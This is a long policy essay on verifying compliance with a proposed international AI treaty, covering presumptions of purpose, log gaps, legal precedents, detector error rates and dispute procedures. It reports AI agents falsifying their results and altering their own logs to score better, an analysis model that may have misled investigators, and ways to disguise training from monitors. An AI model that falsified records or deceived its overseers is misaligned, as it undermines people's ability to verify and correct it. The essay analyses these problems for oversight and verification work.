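METR still had good reasons to write "seemed". The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators' data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity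 on the main message board. Agents had falsified results in more than 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The investigators' remit did not include explaining why training had produced agents that behaved this way.

METR attached no probability to its conclusion. The evidence seems strong enough to establish the main motive on the balance of probabilities, and perhaps to the clear and convincing standard, but it is not conclusive. The investigators had a cooperative host, who answered their questions and invited them back twice with more data. Inspectors in a country that resented their presence would probably get less help. Other governments would find the conclusion hard to check, because OpenAI limited the verbatim extracts of reasoning to thirty.

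This kind of evidence may also become scarcer, because models may come to solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Even a clear record of an agent's purpose does not establish its operator's purpose. OpenAI had told its agents to use a particular method, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Similarly, the chatbot company's log might show that an agent set out to improve AI training in general, while the employee who started it wanted only a cheaper chatbot. Whether the state had then broken its obligations would depend on what it had promised to prevent.

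### Presuming the purpose

For large training runs, Scher and colleagues avoid the question of purpose by using a presumption, a rule that treats one fact as established once another is shown. Under Article II(2)(a) of their draft agreement, AI development that breaks the training limits in Article IV without authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

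The accuser then has to show only that the run was too large and unauthorised, not what the developer intended. Inspectors can check the size against the log, the chips and the power readings, and whether the run was authorised is a yes-or-no question.

Honest developers can ask for permission in advance. A state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The Technical Body can also make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

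The presumption does not cover the draft's separate ban on research, so it would not help anyone accuse the chatbot company over one small experiment. But agents can run many small experiments, and the draft counts a large-scale search through training settings as a single training run. The company's experiment took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Some 500 like it would total 10²² FLOP, and 1,000 chips could finish them in about three hours, so a company might need approval even though each experiment was small. Above 10²² FLOP, a run may also use only techniques on an approved list, so using an unlisted optimizer would be a breach whatever the company's purpose.

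Critics could object that developers will break the limits by mistake. Suppose a company trains a model with 8-bit numbers and counts each operation as half of a 16-bit one. It performs 1.6 × 10²² operations, records them as 8 × 10²¹ and concludes that it is below the 10²² FLOP threshold for approval. The draft uses whichever count is higher, so the company has broken the rules without lying. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but companies that train close to it sometimes would.

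Such a mistake could have severe consequences. An unapproved run breaks Article IV whatever its purpose. The presumption adds that the state was seeking superintelligence, which the parties promise in Article I not to do. An arithmetical error is poor evidence for that charge, which is about the gravest one state could make against another under a draft treaty whose preamble warns of the deaths of all people.

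The Supreme Court of Canada struck down a comparable presumption in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil. Canadian law then required anyone caught with an illegal drug to prove that they did not mean to sell it. The judges held that this violated the presumption of innocence, and that possessing a small amount doesn't imply an intention to sell. By the same reasoning, a secret run slightly over 10²² FLOP is hardly evidence of a forbidden aim, though one of 10²⁵ FLOP is good evidence.

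Defenders of the presumption can reply that only the accused state has the code, the data and the staff. Tax authorities expect people to document their deductions for much the same reason. This justifies asking the state to explain itself, but only if a good explanation can rebut the presumption. The clause neither allows nor forbids rebuttal. A fairer clause would let the state rebut the presumption by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that the run had a permitted purpose.

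The draft already contains some provisions that help separate mistakes from cheating. A state that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and report it to the Technical Body. *Article IX*, in the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires every party to set up a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries and makes the penalties for individual researchers proportionate to the violation. If prompt reporting also cancelled the presumption, a company that noticed its own miscount would have a strong reason to report it.

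A harder problem is that a rival can withhold permission. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10²² FLOP. If China refused an American run out of spite and the Americans went ahead, the draft would presume that they were seeking superintelligence. The exceptions don't solve this, because the United States and China can each veto those too. Requiring inspectors to give written reasons that a third party could review would reduce the problem, though either country might reject such a review.

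### When the accused controls the evidence

An accuser may ask for an adverse inference when its case depends on records that the accused state has lost, withheld or destroyed. The accuser argues that the state would have produced the records if they had supported its account.

The International Court of Justice limited this kind of argument in the Corfu Channel case. It let Britain prove by inference that Albania knew of the minelaying, but held that Albania's exclusive control of its waters did not in itself make it responsible for the mines or shift the burden of proof. The court still required positive facts from which to infer what Albania knew. Albania had watched the channel closely in the months before the explosions, and experts who visited the coast found that lookouts there would have noticed the minelaying in normal weather.

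The Court was equally careful when Britain withheld the naval orders for the destroyers' passage on grounds of secrecy. It drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' conduct already showed.

A similar approach would suit a data centre that inspectors can't freely enter. They could use indirect evidence, such as chip deliveries, heat from the building or a gap in the log. The weight of a gap would depend on how often innocent data centres have them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of innocent data centres lose some log entries in any month, and that half of the guilty ones destroy some. A gap would then be ten times as likely at a guilty site. An inspector who had put the chance of guilt at 5% would raise it to about 34% after finding a gap, which would be enough to justify a visit but not to establish a breach.

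The timing could make a gap much more incriminating. If inspectors copy the logs once a month, an innocent failure has about a one in ten chance of falling in the three days before they arrive. A state with something to hide might well wait until then to delete records. If all the deliberate deletions fell in those three days, a gap in that period would be 100 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one, and the same inspector would put the probability of guilt at 84%.

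### The Moscow laboratory

Such inferences matter less if negotiators make the delivery of authentic records a separate obligation. For example, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) suspended the Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in 2015 after investigators exposed a state-sponsored doping scheme. It reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that WADA received the authentic test data from the former Moscow laboratory by the end of the year. WADA's team copied the data in January 2019, and its experts concluded that someone had tampered with it.

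In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport found that on 17 December 2018 somebody had set the database's clock back to November 2015, added and deleted files, erased at least 450 backups and overwritten the disk's free space with zeros. Somebody also deleted the logs of these commands. In the first nine days of January, 19,982 files and folders disappeared. After one session, somebody tried to reset the clock to 8 January 2019 but confused the day with the month and set it to 1 August.

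Somebody had also rewritten three old messages between laboratory staff, inserted ten and removed 25. The new messages made it appear that the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the doping scheme, had been extorting money from athletes. WADA had an independent copy of the database from a whistleblower, and its experts also recovered fragments of the original messages from deleted space on the Russian system itself. RUSADA's expert said he or she had no explanation for how the fragments could have got there unless the whistleblower's copy was genuine.

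The laboratory's system administrator called his work routine maintenance, and said that he had removed log entries to avoid confusion. The arbitrators rejected this for several reasons:

- WADA and the Russian authorities had corresponded at length about preserving the evidence. Anyone doing major maintenance at such a moment would have recorded it and told WADA. The arbitrators considered this sufficient by itself.
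- Russian experts said that the administrator had deleted the backups to free disk space, but about 93% of the disk was already free.
- WADA's experts found no similar deletions at the start of earlier years.
- A technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign that the databases had been unstable.

RUSADA also argued that none of the changes had affected any doping results. The arbitrators said they did not strictly need to decide this, because the obligation was to deliver authentic data. WADA therefore did not have to prove what all the missing files had contained. The arbitrators still accepted evidence that records for three athletes' samples had been altered.

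The standard of proof in the Moscow case was the balance of probabilities, which the anti-doping rules prescribe for cases against organisations. When individual athletes face doping charges, arbitrators use "comfortable satisfaction", a standard that rises with the seriousness of the allegation, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Olga Zaytseva v. IOC* (2020) explains. The choice of standard made no difference in the Moscow case, since the arbitrators said the evidence also met the stricter standard of ordinary Swiss law.

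RUSADA was held responsible for data it had never controlled. The Russian Investigative Committee, a state body, held the laboratory during the tampering, and WADA did not accuse RUSADA of taking part. But the rules did not accept government interference as an excuse, and the arbitrators agreed with WADA that the system would otherwise be "toothless". RUSADA did not appeal, but it called the assessment of the facts one-sided and protested that it had done nothing wrong itself (RUSADA, 2021).

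That complaint has some force in sport, where an agency with little power was held responsible for a powerful government's actions. It would have much less in an AI treaty, whose parties are governments that can regulate their companies and seize their computers. The draft agreement uses similar language for its training limits, which each party must not "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed. An accuser would not have to show that the government ordered a forbidden run, but might still have to show that the government permitted it, and a state could deny that if a company had deceived its regulators. A duty to deliver authentic logs, worded like RUSADA's, would rule out that defence.

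### When a gap is a breach and when it is an accident

Treating every missing entry as a breach would put every party in constant breach, because ordinary AI software drops records unintentionally. Most of the transcripts in METR's investigation lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because of technical resets. A workable rule would allow losses up to a limit, which inspectors could set by measuring how much compliant data centres lose, and require the state to report anything larger within a day or two.

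Inspectors would then have to decide separately whether a gap broke the duty to keep records and whether it suggests forbidden research. The table gives some plausible answers.

| What inspectors find | Breach of the duty to keep records? | Evidence of forbidden research? |
|---|---|---|
| A crash lost two hours of entries. The company reported it that day, and power readings show idle chips. | No | None |
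| The same loss, but nobody reported it and the chips were busy. | Yes, a minor one | Weak; enough for a visit |
| An AI agent falsified some entries, and the company found and disclosed them. | Yes, with little or no penalty | Depends on what the agent was hiding; little about the state's intentions |
| Somebody deleted one project's entries just before an inspection, and erased the traces. | Yes, a serious one | Strong, if other evidence points the same way |

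The falsified entries are a new problem. In Moscow, the arbitrators could assume that a person had altered the data for a human reason. An AI agent may alter its own log to get a better score on a task, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do, possibly against the wishes of both the organization using it and its government. In such a case, it is reasonable to hold the state responsible for the reliability of its logs, but not to infer that it was hiding something.

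Whether a state disclosed a gap in its logs separates the mild cases from the serious ones better than the size of the gap does. A state can't prevent every crash, but it can report one before inspectors find it. A state could also cheat by reporting false crashes, so inspectors would need to compare the reports with the power readings and watch for a site that crashed unusually often.

The penalty for destroying records has to be close to the penalty for the research they might have revealed. Otherwise a state with something to hide would delete its logs and accept the smaller punishment. British law takes this approach with drivers, who face much the same penalties for refusing a breath test without a reasonable excuse as for failing one.

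## A worked dispute: which standards the logs would meet

The dispute below is invented, as are any of its numbers without a named source. A chatbot company runs a data centre with 1,000 H100 chips. Its government has declared the site to inspectors under an agreement that bans research into cheaper ways of training general-purpose AI models. The site logs 1,000,000 agent jobs in one quarter. The chips sign every entry, and the company sends the log's latest hash to the inspectors each hour. A rival government suspects that 1,000 of the jobs (0.1%) were banned experiments. The accused government lets the inspectors read the whole log, though a real government would probably allow less access.

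Nobody could read a million jobs by hand, so the inspectors start with an automated reader, an AI program that checks each job's instructions, tool calls and code and flags any that look like banned research. It catches 90% of banned jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

### From a flag to a finding about one job

The reader flags 900 of the 1,000 banned jobs. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted jobs, or 9,990. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged jobs are banned, so a flagged job has about an 8% chance of being banned.

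Human experts then read the flagged jobs. Each expert condemns 80% of the banned jobs they read and 5% of the permitted ones. The second expert reads only the jobs that the first condemned, and the two experts' mistakes are independent. The last column of the table uses the average probability that judges in the survey attached to each standard.

| Stage | Jobs left | Of which banned | Chance that a job is banned | Highest standard met |
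|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | None |
| Flagged by the automated reader | 10,890 | 900 | 8% | None |
| Condemned by one expert | 1,220 | 720 | 59% | Balance of probabilities |
| Condemned by both experts | 601 | 576 | 96% | Conclusive proof |

A flagged job has an 8% chance of being banned, far below the 42% that judges attached to suspicion, so a flag does not justify an accusation. The cost formula does justify having an expert read the job if missing a banned one is more than about 11 times as harmful as reading an innocent one. At ten minutes a job, the first expert would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work, to read all the flagged jobs.

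Even at 96%, about 25 of the 601 jobs that both experts judge to be banned are actually permitted, and 424 banned jobs are missed. The percentages also depend on the rival being right about how many jobs were banned. If only 100 were, less than 1% of flagged jobs would be banned, and a job that both experts judged to be banned would have a 70% chance of being so.

### When both experts make the same mistake

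The second expert raises the probability to 96% only if the two experts' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose both learned their trade in laboratories that train large models, and both treat any altered optimizer as a sign of forbidden research. If neither knows that this company retrains its chatbot every week, they would wrongly flag the same jobs. If the second expert repeated every judgment of the first, the probability would stay at 59%.

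Most pairs of experts would fall in between. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three AI models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the models always erred together. For human forecasters, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If the two experts' errors had a correlation in the human range, a job that both condemned would have a 79 to 89% chance of being banned. At 0.77, the chance would be 64%. Forecasting is a different task from reading logs, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that an inspectorate which replaced its two experts with two AI models would lose most of the benefit of a second opinion.

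Adding more models might not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), accurate models share more of their errors than inaccurate ones, so choosing the best models would make the problem worse. Inspectors would do better to pick experts with different backgrounds, such as one who has run chatbots and one who has trained large models.

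The invented error rate of 5% may also be too low. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that human coders with half an hour of training agreed 75.4% of the time when judging from abstracts whether research papers used AI methods. The two invented experts would agree on about 89% of the flagged jobs. If they wrongly condemned 15% of innocent jobs, they would agree on about 74%, close to the coders' rate. One expert's verdict against a job would then be right only 32% of the time. If two independent experts both condemned it, they would be right 72% of the time. Trained inspectors should do better than these coders, but the purpose of an experiment is also harder to judge than the method in an abstract.

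### What published detectors achieve

Researchers have published error rates for programs that do parts of the automated reader's job. The best-measured ones recognise training from a chip's electrical behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw and temperature, during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs.

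In that experiment, 97% of the flags were right because well over half of the runs were training. In the invented case, only 3% would be right, even if all of the banned jobs and none of the innocent ones were training runs. The detector's error rates would be the same, but training runs would be far rarer.

Chip readings have another weakness, because the accused state's software reports them and could fake them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead used a current probe that an inspector could own, clamped around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to tell training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart, with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before.

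Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the stretches in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of those in which the chip was idle.

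However, power readings can't identify a purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect chip activity to depend little on content, so a model answering questions about sport would look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. The chatbot company may legally train models every week, and all three detectors would flag that training too.

Programs that read content come closer to what the inspectors need. The AI company Anthropic, working with the US nuclear security agency and Energy Department laboratories, built one that separated worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. For its model Claude Fable 5, the company also introduced a safeguard against requests for help developing leading language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's examples,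 which include distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design.

Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of the affected requests were innocent or how many forbidden ones got through. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov objects that code for distributed training follows the same patterns whether somebody is building a leading model or a small one for their own product. The chatbot company could raise the same objection to the automated reader.

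Very low false alarm rates are possible in some fields. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that protects Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In a month-long trial on real traffic, its first stage passed 5.5% of requests to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. A research reader with as few false flags would greatly change the invented case. But most requests to Claude have nothing to do with the subjects that system covers, whereas much of the chatbot company's normal work resembles banned research.

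The table applies these rates to the invented log. It treats each job as a single reading and assumes that the detector identifies banned research as accurately as it identifies the subject it was built to detect.

| Detector | Catches | Wrongly flags | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reader | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.9% | 3.06% | 3% |
| Kimpson | 99.9% | 0.6% | 14% |
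| Anthropic's nuclear classifier, if both kinds of error are 4% | 96% | 4% | 2% |
| A reader with the refusal rate of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, if it caught 90% | 90% | 0.05% | 64% |

*Transect* (2026) is closer to the inspectors' task than any of these. It describes an AI scanner that reads the records of research agents and labels their work by category, such as experiment design or debugging. When one agent delegates work to another, the scanner labels what the first agent asked for, which may differ from what the second did. In one record, the scanner found little research other than debugging over a long stretch. The agent may have done little research, or the scanner may have missed it.

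None of these programs has a measured error rate for telling banned AI research from permitted AI research, so this example keeps the invented rates. Those rates probably understate how often the log reader would be wrong, because the company's permitted work is so similar to the banned kind.

### Is the site as a whole in breach?

The inspectors may care less about any single job than about whether the site did banned research at all. The reader would mistakenly flag about 10,000 of a million innocent jobs, and here it flagged 10,890. If its error rate is exactly 1%, the standard deviation of the total is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5 flags. The 890 extra flags would put the total about nine standard deviations above the expected number, which would be overwhelming evidence.

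But nobody would know the error rate that precisely. If it could easily be 0.9% or 1.1% instead of 1%, an innocent site would produce 10,000 flags, give or take 1,000. The 890 extra flags would then be less than one standard deviation above the expected number, and an innocent company whose work looked slightly more suspicious than average would produce the same total.

Inspectors can measure the error rate by planting test jobs that they already know to be innocent or banned, much as the OPCW sends control samples to its laboratories. They would mix these with real jobs so that neither the reader nor the experts could tell them apart. The innocent jobs would measure false flags, and the banned ones would measure misses.

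If inspectors planted 10,000 innocent jobs to measure the rate of false flags, the reader would flag about 100, give or take 10, so the inspectors would know the rate only to within about a tenth of its value. They would need to plant about 127,000 to put the 890 extra flags three standard deviations above chance. Running the reader on that many jobs takes little compute, but finding 127,000 that are certainly innocent and resemble the company's work would be hard.

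The experts' verdicts are easier to test. If the whole site were innocent, the first expert would condemn about 500 of the 10,000 flagged jobs, compared with 1,220 at the accused site. To condemn 1,220 at an innocent site, the expert would have to be wrong about 12% of the jobs instead of 5%. Planting some 300 innocent jobs of the kind the reader flags would distinguish between the two rates, since the expert would condemn about 15 of them at the lower rate and 37 at the higher. The planted jobs would still have to be as easy to mistake for banned research as the company's own, and the company would surely argue that they were not.

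Planted jobs are also the only practical way to measure what the reader misses. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) instead checked a reader's verdicts by hand. The reader was an AI program that had searched posts by AI agents for private details about the agents' owners. People checked 600 of the posts it flagged and found that it was wrong on 12% of those it had marked as high-confidence and 41% of those it had marked as medium-confidence. They also read 361 posts that it had passed as harmless and found that 6 gave away such details.

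That works if the missed items are common. In the invented case, the reader passes about 989,000 jobs, of which 100 are banned, so a sample of 361 would have only about a 4% chance of containing any of them. If the inspectors plant 300 banned jobs instead, a reader that catches 90% should flag about 270, give or take 5. OpenAI already tests the system that monitors its own agents in a similar way, using recorded incidents and simulated attacks, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

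Kimpson's experiments show how planting can go wrong. In one, the detector failed because the record of permitted work was incomplete. It missed all 188 hidden training episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so the failure was not apparent. Planting ordinary training exposed the fault, because the faulty detector flagged only 0.17% of that training, while a working one flagged all of it.

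In another experiment, Kimpson put 18 stretches of training among the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every stretch of one disguised training run, but still flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training. Inspectors who tested the detector by planting ordinary training would therefore have found nothing wrong, so they have to plant banned jobs that somebody has tried hard to disguise.

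### A random check of 3,000 jobs

The inspectors could also ignore the reader and pick jobs at random. If 0.1% of the logged jobs are banned, a sample of 3,000 contains three banned jobs on average and has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one.

Whoever checks the sample also has to recognise the banned jobs in it. An expert with the error rates above would label two or three banned jobs and about 150 innocent ones as banned. If a second, independent expert then read those, about two banned jobs and seven or eight innocent ones would remain, so a job that both experts labelled as banned would have only a 20% chance of being banned. For the flagged jobs, the same pair of experts brought that chance to 96% because the automated reader had already removed nearly all of the innocent ones.

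A random check is more useful for testing the reader, because it includes jobs that the reader passed. It can also put an upper bound on how much banned research the site could have done. If a checker who never made mistakes found no banned work in 3,000 randomly chosen jobs, the inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the jobs in the log were banned. The log could still contain 1,000 banned experiments, as many as the rival government alleged.

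### The missing 2%

The inspectors' meters show that the chips were busy for longer than the log records. The log gives each job's start and stop times, so the inspectors can compare hours directly, without estimating how efficiently the chips ran. Over a 90-day quarter, 1,000 chips have 2.16 million chip-hours, so the missing 2% is 43,200 chip-hours, equivalent to 20 chips running unlogged all quarter.

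The gap is large compared with what research needs. At full speed, those chip-hours would provide about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 15 times the level at which the draft agreement requires approval for a training run. The study of algorithmic innovations that Scher cites found that about half used around 10²¹ FLOP or less. The missing hours could supply enough compute for about 150 projects of that size.

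Much depends on how accurate the meters are. If the comparison has a standard error of half a percentage point, the gap is four standard errors wide and almost certainly real. If the standard error is two points, the gap is too small to trigger the kind of alarm the IAEA uses for nuclear material. A real gap may also have an innocent explanation, such as a rack of 20 chips that engineers use to test new hardware and never connected to the logging system.

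Probes on the power supply could test that explanation. If the inspectors put the chance that the missing work was training at 10%, and a detector then classified the recorded current as training, the chance would rise to 78% with the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari and to 95% with Kimpson's. Repeating the reading for hours would add less evidence than independent readings would, because if the detector misclassified an unusual hardware test once, it would probably do so every time.

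A state expecting probes would try to disguise its training. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught only 43% of the runs in the worst case, where the operator adjusted a small part of a model and hid those steps among ordinary use. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe initially caught 48 to 88% of training disguised in a similar way, and at least 98% once they added a rule that looked for the brief dip in power at the end of each training step. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28 to 69%. Kimpson's better figures come from a test on one chip and one small model, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

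A positive reading would show that the company had trained something and left it out of the log, but not that the training was banned.

### What each system would probably conclude

The table assumes that the meters are accurate enough that the gap is real, and that the experts' mistakes overlap about as much as human forecasters' mistakes do. The last three columns show what a body following each system's practice would probably conclude.

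| Claim | Highest standard met | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA Board | US State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log is authentic | Conclusive proof | True | True | True |
| The log is complete | None, because the meters contradict it | Explain by a deadline | Unable to verify; non-compliance if the state won't cooperate | Violation, if the agreement requires complete logs |
| The condemned jobs ran as logged | Clear and convincing evidence | True | True | True |
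| They were banned research | Clear and convincing evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe it | Probably left open | Compliance concern |
| The state is responsible | Depends on the agreement's wording | Responsible | Responsible for the missing records | Responsible for the missing records |

The incriminating entries are easy to authenticate, since the company's hashes reached the inspectors within the hour. The claim that the jobs ran as logged is slightly weaker, because agents sometimes falsify their own results and inspectors can't yet repeat every training run exactly.

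Purpose is the weakest point in the case against the company. If the experts' mistakes overlap, a job that both call banned has a 79 to 89% chance of being banned, which is above the 73% that judges attached to clear and convincing evidence. The chance falls just below 73% if the experts wrongly call 15% of permitted jobs banned, even when their mistakes are unrelated. Neither case reaches conclusive proof.

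Investigators who followed the OPCW's practice would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a job was banned research. They would probably publish a list of such jobs and leave the verdict on compliance to the member states. As they did with Syria, the members could set a deadline, in this case for the company to account fully for the missing chip-hours. The company should be able to do so whether or not it did banned research.

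By analogy with its rule for nuclear material, the IAEA's Board could conclude that inspectors were unable to verify that nobody had used the missing chip-hours for forbidden work. That would be easier than proving what the jobs were for. Whether the Board then found non-compliance would probably depend on how the state behaved. If the government opened the company's files, dismissed the team responsible and connected the missing rack to the log, it might avoid a finding, as South Korea and Egypt did. If it refused to explain the gap, its case would be more like Iran's in 2025.

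The State Department would probably split the case in two. The missing hours breach a written duty, so it could call them a violation. For the banned research, it would more likely record a concern, as it did in 2019 over suspected Chinese nuclear tests. Intelligence about the company's plans, such as an intercepted message about what the optimizer was for, might lead it to call the research a violation too. The department could then leave the message out of the public report, and the company would have no chance to answer it.

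State responsibility would depend on whether the agreement makes governments answerable for everything at their declared sites or only forbids them to permit such research. In the second case the log would help little, because it contains the company's instructions to its agents and would rarely show what the government knew. On these facts there would be no more than a suspicion that the government had permitted the research.

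The accuser could avoid arguing about purpose by showing that the banned jobs belonged to a single search, which the draft agreement would count as one training run. The logs of one agent's instructions to another might well show this. But if each job used as much computation as the company's optimizer experiment, the 576 jobs that both experts judged to be banned would total about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely over the threshold for approval.

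## Who would decide

The evidence against the invented chatbot company could lead to a finding of violation or concern, or to no finding, depending on who judged it. The table lists six plausible kinds of decider for an AI dispute, how sure each would have to be, and whether the accused state could block its decision.

| Decider | Example | How sure it must be | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
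| One accusing state | US State Department | As sure as it chooses | No, but the verdict binds nobody else |
| Two-power council | The draft agreement | Not stated | Yes, if it is one of the two |
| Elected board | IAEA Board of Governors | Each government decides for itself | Only with enough allies |
| Technical body | OPCW investigators | Reasonable grounds | No, but it can refuse them access |
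| Court or arbitral panel | International Court of Justice | "Fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges | Often, by refusing to accept the court's authority |
| Regulator | European Commission | Not stated in the law | No, but a company can appeal |

In these examples, only the court and the investigators have named a standard of proof, and both chose it themselves.

### What happens when the deciders disagree

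A default rule settles what happens when a body's members do not agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 Council members vote to stop it. Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour on a 51-member Executive Council, which must decide within 96 hours of the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes, so if both sit on the council, the accuser needs 30 of the other 49 votes. An abstention therefore helps the accuser under the chemical treaty and the accused under the test-ban treaty.

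Neither treaty states how likely a breach must be, but the voting rules have much the same effect as a threshold. Suppose every government on a council agrees on the probability of a breach, and the thresholds at which they would support an inspection are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead if 11 governments support it, which happens at a probability of 25%. A majority of a 35-member board would require 50%, and the test-ban rule would require 58%. Real governments also vote with their allies, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

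In June 2025, 19 of the IAEA Board's 35 governors, or 54%, supported its finding against Iran. The same share of the test-ban council would be about 28 votes, two short of the number needed just to send inspectors.

Starting a test-ban inspection takes 30 votes in the council. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all the members, which is 26 votes, decides within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling for samples requires a new majority in favour.

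*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites a warning from the US National Academy of Sciences that the treaty's council may demand so much evidence that it never orders an inspection. The concern is reasonable, but an easier voting rule might not solve the problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a very easy one, and no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

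The test-ban treaty also encourages members to question each other before they request an inspection, and a member must answer within 48 hours. If the accuser goes through the council instead, the exchange takes at most four days. Some negotiators wanted to make this step compulsory, according to Chalmers and Wingo, while others feared that it would waste time as the traces of a test faded. Under the compromise, an accuser that requests an inspection must either report what it learned from asking or explain why it did not ask.

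Spending a few days on questions would do less harm in a dispute over signed AI logs, because the state could not secretly rewrite entries whose hashes it had already sent abroad. If the accusation concerned an undeclared data centre, the state could use those days to wipe the disks and remove the chips.

### The draft agreement, step by step

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that judges disputes. If one accused the other over the chatbot company during that time, those two countries would be the only judges.

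The accuser would probably start with its own intelligence. Article X lets every party use satellites and similar means, and forbids the others to interfere with them. The United States and China also each run their own verification effort. The Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it receives or produces to both countries, unfiltered, so they would work from largely the same information apart from their own secrets.

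The accuser then notifies the accused under Article XI. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues halved that because AI work moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the accuser can take the matter to the council, which may have the Technical Body collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection. If the council approves one, the accused must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles that leave. The chemical treaty's timetable for an undeclared site is much slower. Both sides must accept the inspectors, and no country has to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

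If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Those actions range from sabotaging computers to military strikes on data centres.

The table sets out what evidence each step requires and who has to agree to it.

| Step | Evidence required | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | A "concern" | Nobody |
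| Inspect a suspected site | "Credible information" | The United States and China |
| Find a violation | Not stated | The United States and China |
| Take a Protective Action | "Credible evidence" | Nobody beforehand |
| Rule that a Protective Action was unjustified | Not stated | The United States and China |

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, and without it nothing changes. The draft does not define "proactive", but it expressly requires consensus for inspections, and presumably findings of violation need it too. The draft does not bar an accused member from voting. MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", and it might be neutral in a dispute between other countries, such as Brazil and France. In a dispute between the council's own two members, the accused could block both the inspection and the finding of violation.

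The draft makes it harder for a rival to inspect a data centre than to attack it, because the accused could not block an attack. Article XII authorises any party with credible evidence to act, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. An attacker on the council could presumably veto a ruling against itself.

Scher and colleagues would allow a Protective Action only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should come first. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but those deadlines bind only the accused, not the council that would rule. They also argue that no treaty could stop a state from defending itself, and that openly stated threats deter better.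 They are probably right, but the other parties also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. That promise depends on whether the attacker's evidence was credible, so the meaning of "credible" matters a great deal.

The draft never defines "credible", which in ordinary use describes a source more than a probability. A defector's report may be credible, because the defector had access and no obvious reason to lie, and still leave a breach only 20% likely. That might justify an inspection, but it would be a poor basis for an air strike. The draft uses nearly the same phrase for both.

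The draft's presumption about superintelligence further reduces what a government must prove. With credible evidence of an unauthorised training run above the limits, a government could claim a right to act without proving the run's purpose. A state that made an honest miscount could fall under Article XII, though a strike in response would hardly be proportionate.

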